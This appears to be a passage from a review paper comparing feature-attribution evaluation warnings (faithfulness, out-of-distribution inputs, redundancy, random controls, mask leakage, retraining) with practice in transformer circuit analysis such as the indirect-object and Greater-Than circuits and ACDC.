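The table compares the main warnings about feature attribution with what circuit researchers do. "Carried over" means that circuit papers cite explanation research as the source of the idea. "Found again" means that circuit researchers reached a similar idea without citing that research. "Absent" means that the idea does not appear in the main circuit papers from 2022 to 2026, though it may appear in others.

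| Warning or repair | Counterpart in circuit analysis | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A convincing explanation can be unfaithful | Miller and colleagues cite Jacovi and Goldberg, but measure only how well a circuit preserves the output | Carried over, in a narrower form |
| Unfamiliar inputs can cause failure | Redwood Research's objection to zeros and averages; context distortion | Found again |
| Redundant features hide each other's importance | Backup heads and the completeness test | Found again |
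| Compare with random rankings | Random circuits and random edits to known circuits | Found again, but not routine |
| Check that both removal orders agree | Tests in both directions, but no check that they rank circuits alike | Absent |
| The mask can leak the answer | No direct counterpart | Absent, and mostly not needed |
| Fill gaps with realistic content | Activations from matched prompts | Found again |
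| Retrain after removal | None | Absent, for good reason |
| Train the model on incomplete inputs | None for ordinary language models, apart from dropout | Absent |

Redundancy is the clearest example of a problem that was found twice. Hooker and colleagues discussed a label that is positive if either of two features is present. Wang and colleagues motivated their completeness test with a model that contains two identical circuits and succeeds if either one works.

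"Interpretability in the Wild" reports that removing all the name mover heads at once reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because backup heads compensated. Random removals were enough to show that a simpler circuit without the backup heads was incomplete. Under a deliberate search for the worst removals, the full and simpler circuits failed about equally badly.

On unfamiliar activations, circuit researchers have gone further than repeating the old warning. Grant and colleagues point out that some patching experiments multiply the value of an internal feature by up to 15, while researchers often leave untested the assumption that the resulting state is realistic. They offer a way to check for it, which works roughly as follows:

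1. Collect natural activations that are close to the patched one and belong to the class it is meant to represent.
2. Find the few directions in which these natural activations vary most.
3. Remove the part of the patched activation that lies outside those directions.
4. See whether the model's output changes.

If replacing an unusual activation with one that fits the natural data leaves the output unchanged, the unusual part made no difference to the output. This replacement is probably the closest thing circuit analysis has to infilling. In an artificial task, Grant and colleagues also found that the distance between patched and natural activations accounted for 73% of the variation in how well learned directions worked on new classes. That is a correlation in a very small network, but the original objection to deleted pixels rarely came with a direct measurement of how unfamiliar the altered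 images were.

Grant and colleagues also describe a danger that a single deletion curve would not reveal. In their example, a patch leaves a small network's answer correct but sets an unused internal unit to 0.5. Another part of the input, which they call the context, can push the network towards a different answer. By their formula, the context signal normally has to exceed 1.25 to do this, but only 0.75 after the patch. Someone who tested the patch only with weak context signals would see no side effects.

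### Random circuits as a control

Researchers have compared heatmap methods with random rankings since Samek and colleagues' experiments in 2015. A circuit's score needs a similar comparison, because a random circuit of the same size may also preserve some of the model's behaviour. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) includes statistical tests against random circuits. Geng and colleagues describe the paper's tests as checking whether the circuit keeps the behaviour (preservation), whether the behaviour depends on the circuit (localisation), and whether the circuit contains unnecessary parts (minimality).

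Geng and colleagues edited published circuits for another purpose, but the edited circuits can also serve as a random control. The table gives the edited circuits' average held-out behaviour, in per cent, as random edges replaced more of each published circuit.

| Share of edges replaced | None | 5% | 10% | 20% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 99.0 | 94.7 | 87.0 | 66.2 | 53.0 | 47.7 |
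| Greater-Than | 99.7 | 95.7 | 93.4 | 78.5 | 55.7 | 53.7 |
| Docstrings | 34.0 | 31.5 | 27.8 | 23.8 | 13.4 | 10.9 |

These scores can be misread without the control. A circuit made mostly of random edges scores 54% on Greater-Than, so that score wouldn't show that a circuit does half the job. The docstring circuit scores only 34%, but that is about three times the score of its most heavily edited version. The control isn't completely random, since a quarter of the original edges remain even in the last column. Still, the published circuits for indirect objects and Greater-Than are far better than random ones of the same size.

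### Checking that different tests agree

Tomsett and colleagues, and later Rong and colleagues, tested their metrics by checking whether explanations ranked in the same order when the most relevant pixels were removed first as when the least relevant were. Circuit researchers could run a similar check using two choices that Miller and colleagues describe: whether to remove activations from a normal run or restore them in a corrupted one, and whether to do this to the circuit or to everything else. Together these choices give four tests. In a normal run, the model should fail without the circuit and still work without everything else. In a corrupted run, it should recover when researchers restore the circuit's normal activations, but not when they restore only everything else.

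If the tests ranked the same candidate circuits differently, at least some of the rankings would depend on the test as well as on the circuits. Studies often report results from one or two of these tests, but the five circuit papers don't measure how well the tests' rankings agree.

The symmetric relevance gain, which Blücher and colleagues used to reduce such disagreement for heatmaps, would be easy to adapt. MIB already ranks a model's edges and measures normalised faithfulness $f$ as it keeps more and more of them. Let $C_k$ be the circuit with the highest-ranked share $k$ of the edges, and $R_k$ the circuit with the lowest-ranked share $k$. The equivalent score is then

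$$\int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk - \int_0^1 f(R_k)\,dk.$$

The first term is MIB's existing CPR score, and the second is the same score for the reversed ranking. A random ranking would get 0 on average with any ablation. The fully ablated model's score would cancel in the subtraction, which would remove part of the problem with choosing a zero point. That score would still affect the scale, however. As with heatmaps, the subtraction would not remove damage that affects the two sets of edges differently.

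Removal order also matters when an algorithm searches for a circuit. ACDC decides on one edge at a time, so each decision depends on what it has already removed. Conmy and colleagues report one case where considering the edges in a different order changed the results. With an early version of ACDC on the indirect-object task, they also saw the logit difference range from 1.5 to 5.0 during a single run, compared with 3.55 for the full model, so the same edge could look harmful at one point in the search and useful at another.

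### Why mask leakage is mostly a different problem

ROAR deletes different pixels from each image, so the pattern of missing pixels can reveal the class to a retrained model. A circuit test normally removes the same components for every prompt in a task. In Rong and colleagues' formula, the mask $M$ is then a constant, and a constant contains no information about which answer is right for a particular prompt:

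$$I(M; C) = 0.$$

The model also isn't retrained, so it has no opportunity to learn what the mask means.

A mask can still contain information about the task as a whole, especially if an algorithm chose it to get a good score. Conmy and colleagues checked for this by running their search methods on a network whose weights they had reset, which should have removed any circuit for the task. All the methods got significantly closer to the target behaviour with the trained network. But with zero ablation, two methods, one that ranks components by gradients and one that learns a mask, could also improve the reset network's score. Conmy and colleagues take this as a sign that these methods are more likely to find circuits that don't exist. The behaviour must have come at least partly from the choice of what to cut. A reset network is therefore a useful control whenever an algorithm optimises a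 circuit, as a network trained on masks alone was for ROAR.

### Why circuit researchers shouldn't retrain

Retraining is the best-known repair in feature attribution, but it would defeat the purpose of studying a circuit. A claim about which heads GPT-2 small uses to find an indirect object applies to one particular set of weights. If researchers deleted those heads and retrained the model, it could learn the task with other heads. Its success would then show what GPT-2's design can learn, but very little about what the original heads did.

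Reviewers made a similar objection to ROAR, but it is stronger for circuits. Someone evaluating heatmaps may reasonably want to know which pixels contain information about the label, regardless of which model uses it, but head 9 in layer 9 has no such meaning outside its own model. Madsen and colleagues also cite evidence that models with the same accuracy can have contradictory explanations, so a retrained model's good performance would not show that it works like the original.

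Retraining is the right procedure for some questions, such as how a particular example affected training. One method in Zhang and colleagues' framework removes the example, trains the model again and measures the difference. Conmy and colleagues instead reduced the training involved when they adapted subnetwork probing. The original method learns a mask and trains a small classifier on the remaining network's activations. They dropped the classifier and learned only the mask.

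### What matched prompts make possible

Circuit researchers also need some of the other repairs less, because they usually write their own prompts. They can write two prompts that differ in one chosen respect and swap activations between them. Photographs rarely come in such pairs, so researchers who delete pixels have to invent the missing content.

Wang and colleagues used this freedom to find out what one group of heads in their circuit communicates. These heads steer attention away from the repeated name, such as "John". They could do it by passing on the name itself or its position in the sentence. Wang and colleagues wrote sets of prompts that changed the two kinds of information separately. Using different names in the same places changed only the first kind, and reversing the order of the first two names changed only the second. They then swapped in the heads' outputs from each set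 and measured the logit difference:

| Information about the name | Original position | Reversed position |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

A simple sum describes these results fairly well:

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}}.$$

Here $S_{\text{pos}}$ is 1 for the original position and −1 for the reversed one, and $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 1, 0 or −1 for the original, random or reversed name. Position matters more than twice as much as the name, and the average error is 7% of the original logit difference. Wang and colleagues also replaced the heads' outputs with those from sentences that had longer openings but the same distance between the two mentions of "John". The logit difference barely changed, from 3.56 to 3.57, so the heads probably pass on a relative position.

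Matched prompts can separate two kinds of information more cleanly than any grey square or generated background, which is a good reason for circuit researchers to prefer them to infilling by a generator. But the warning about unfamiliar inputs still applies. Geng and colleagues point out that a signal can be natural in the prompt it came from and still disrupt a circuit that is processing another prompt. Blücher and colleagues had seen the same problem when they covered parts of one photograph with patches from another.

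### Models trained for the test

The remaining repair is to make the altered states part of a model's training. Madsen and colleagues turn this into a condition that any faithful explanation has to meet. In their definition, an explanation is faithful if it satisfies two requirements:

- Agreement: the explanation's scores predict what will happen when someone intervenes on the model. If $\Delta \ell_y$ is the real change in the score for output $y$ and $\hat{\Delta} \ell_y$ is the predicted one, then $|\Delta \ell_y - \hat{\Delta} \ell_y| \le \xi$ for some chosen tolerance $\xi$.
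- Validity: the interventions belong to a "training-supported intervention family", meaning that training included the altered states or explicitly prepared the model for them.

By this standard, a deletion curve made with grey pixels on an ordinary classifier is invalid even if it ranks explanations sensibly. The standard settles by definition whether a fixed model needs familiar inputs. It doesn't refute Hase and colleagues' point that the model's response to an unfamiliar input is still a fact about that model.

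To meet the requirement, Madsen and colleagues built Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. During training, each token is masked with a probability that varies from 0 to 1, and the model learns to restore the missing tokens. This extends earlier work on masked training from fine-tuning to all of pretraining. Because the model has been trained on text with missing tokens, a researcher can measure a token's importance by replacing it with a mask and recording the change in the output. Steerling-8B scores within about 10% of the average for similar-sized models that used 2 to 16 times as much compute, so a model trained this way still seems usable for ordinary work.

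The condition is looser for changes inside the model. Steerling-8B represents topics such as sports or politics as directions in its activations, and an edit to one of them counts as valid if it stays within the range of observed or sampled values. This may not be enough, because two values can each be normal while their combination never occurs, as in Grant and colleagues' disc. The problem is less serious in Steerling-8B because the topics' contributions to the output score are added together, so changing one topic has the same effect on that score whatever the others are. This is not guaranteed for attention heads in the middle of a transformer, because later layers combine their outputs in complicated ways.

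For the circuits studied so far, almost every ablation would fail the validity requirement. GPT-2 small was never trained with a whole head missing, or with one head's output taken from a different sentence. Future models could be trained on such states, but the training might change the circuits. A model that often had to work without some of its heads might learn more backups, and each backup would make it harder to tell which heads the model normally relies on. Madsen and colleagues' guarantee covers particular questions about input tokens, topics and training data, and they say it doesn't extend to every neuron or attention head.
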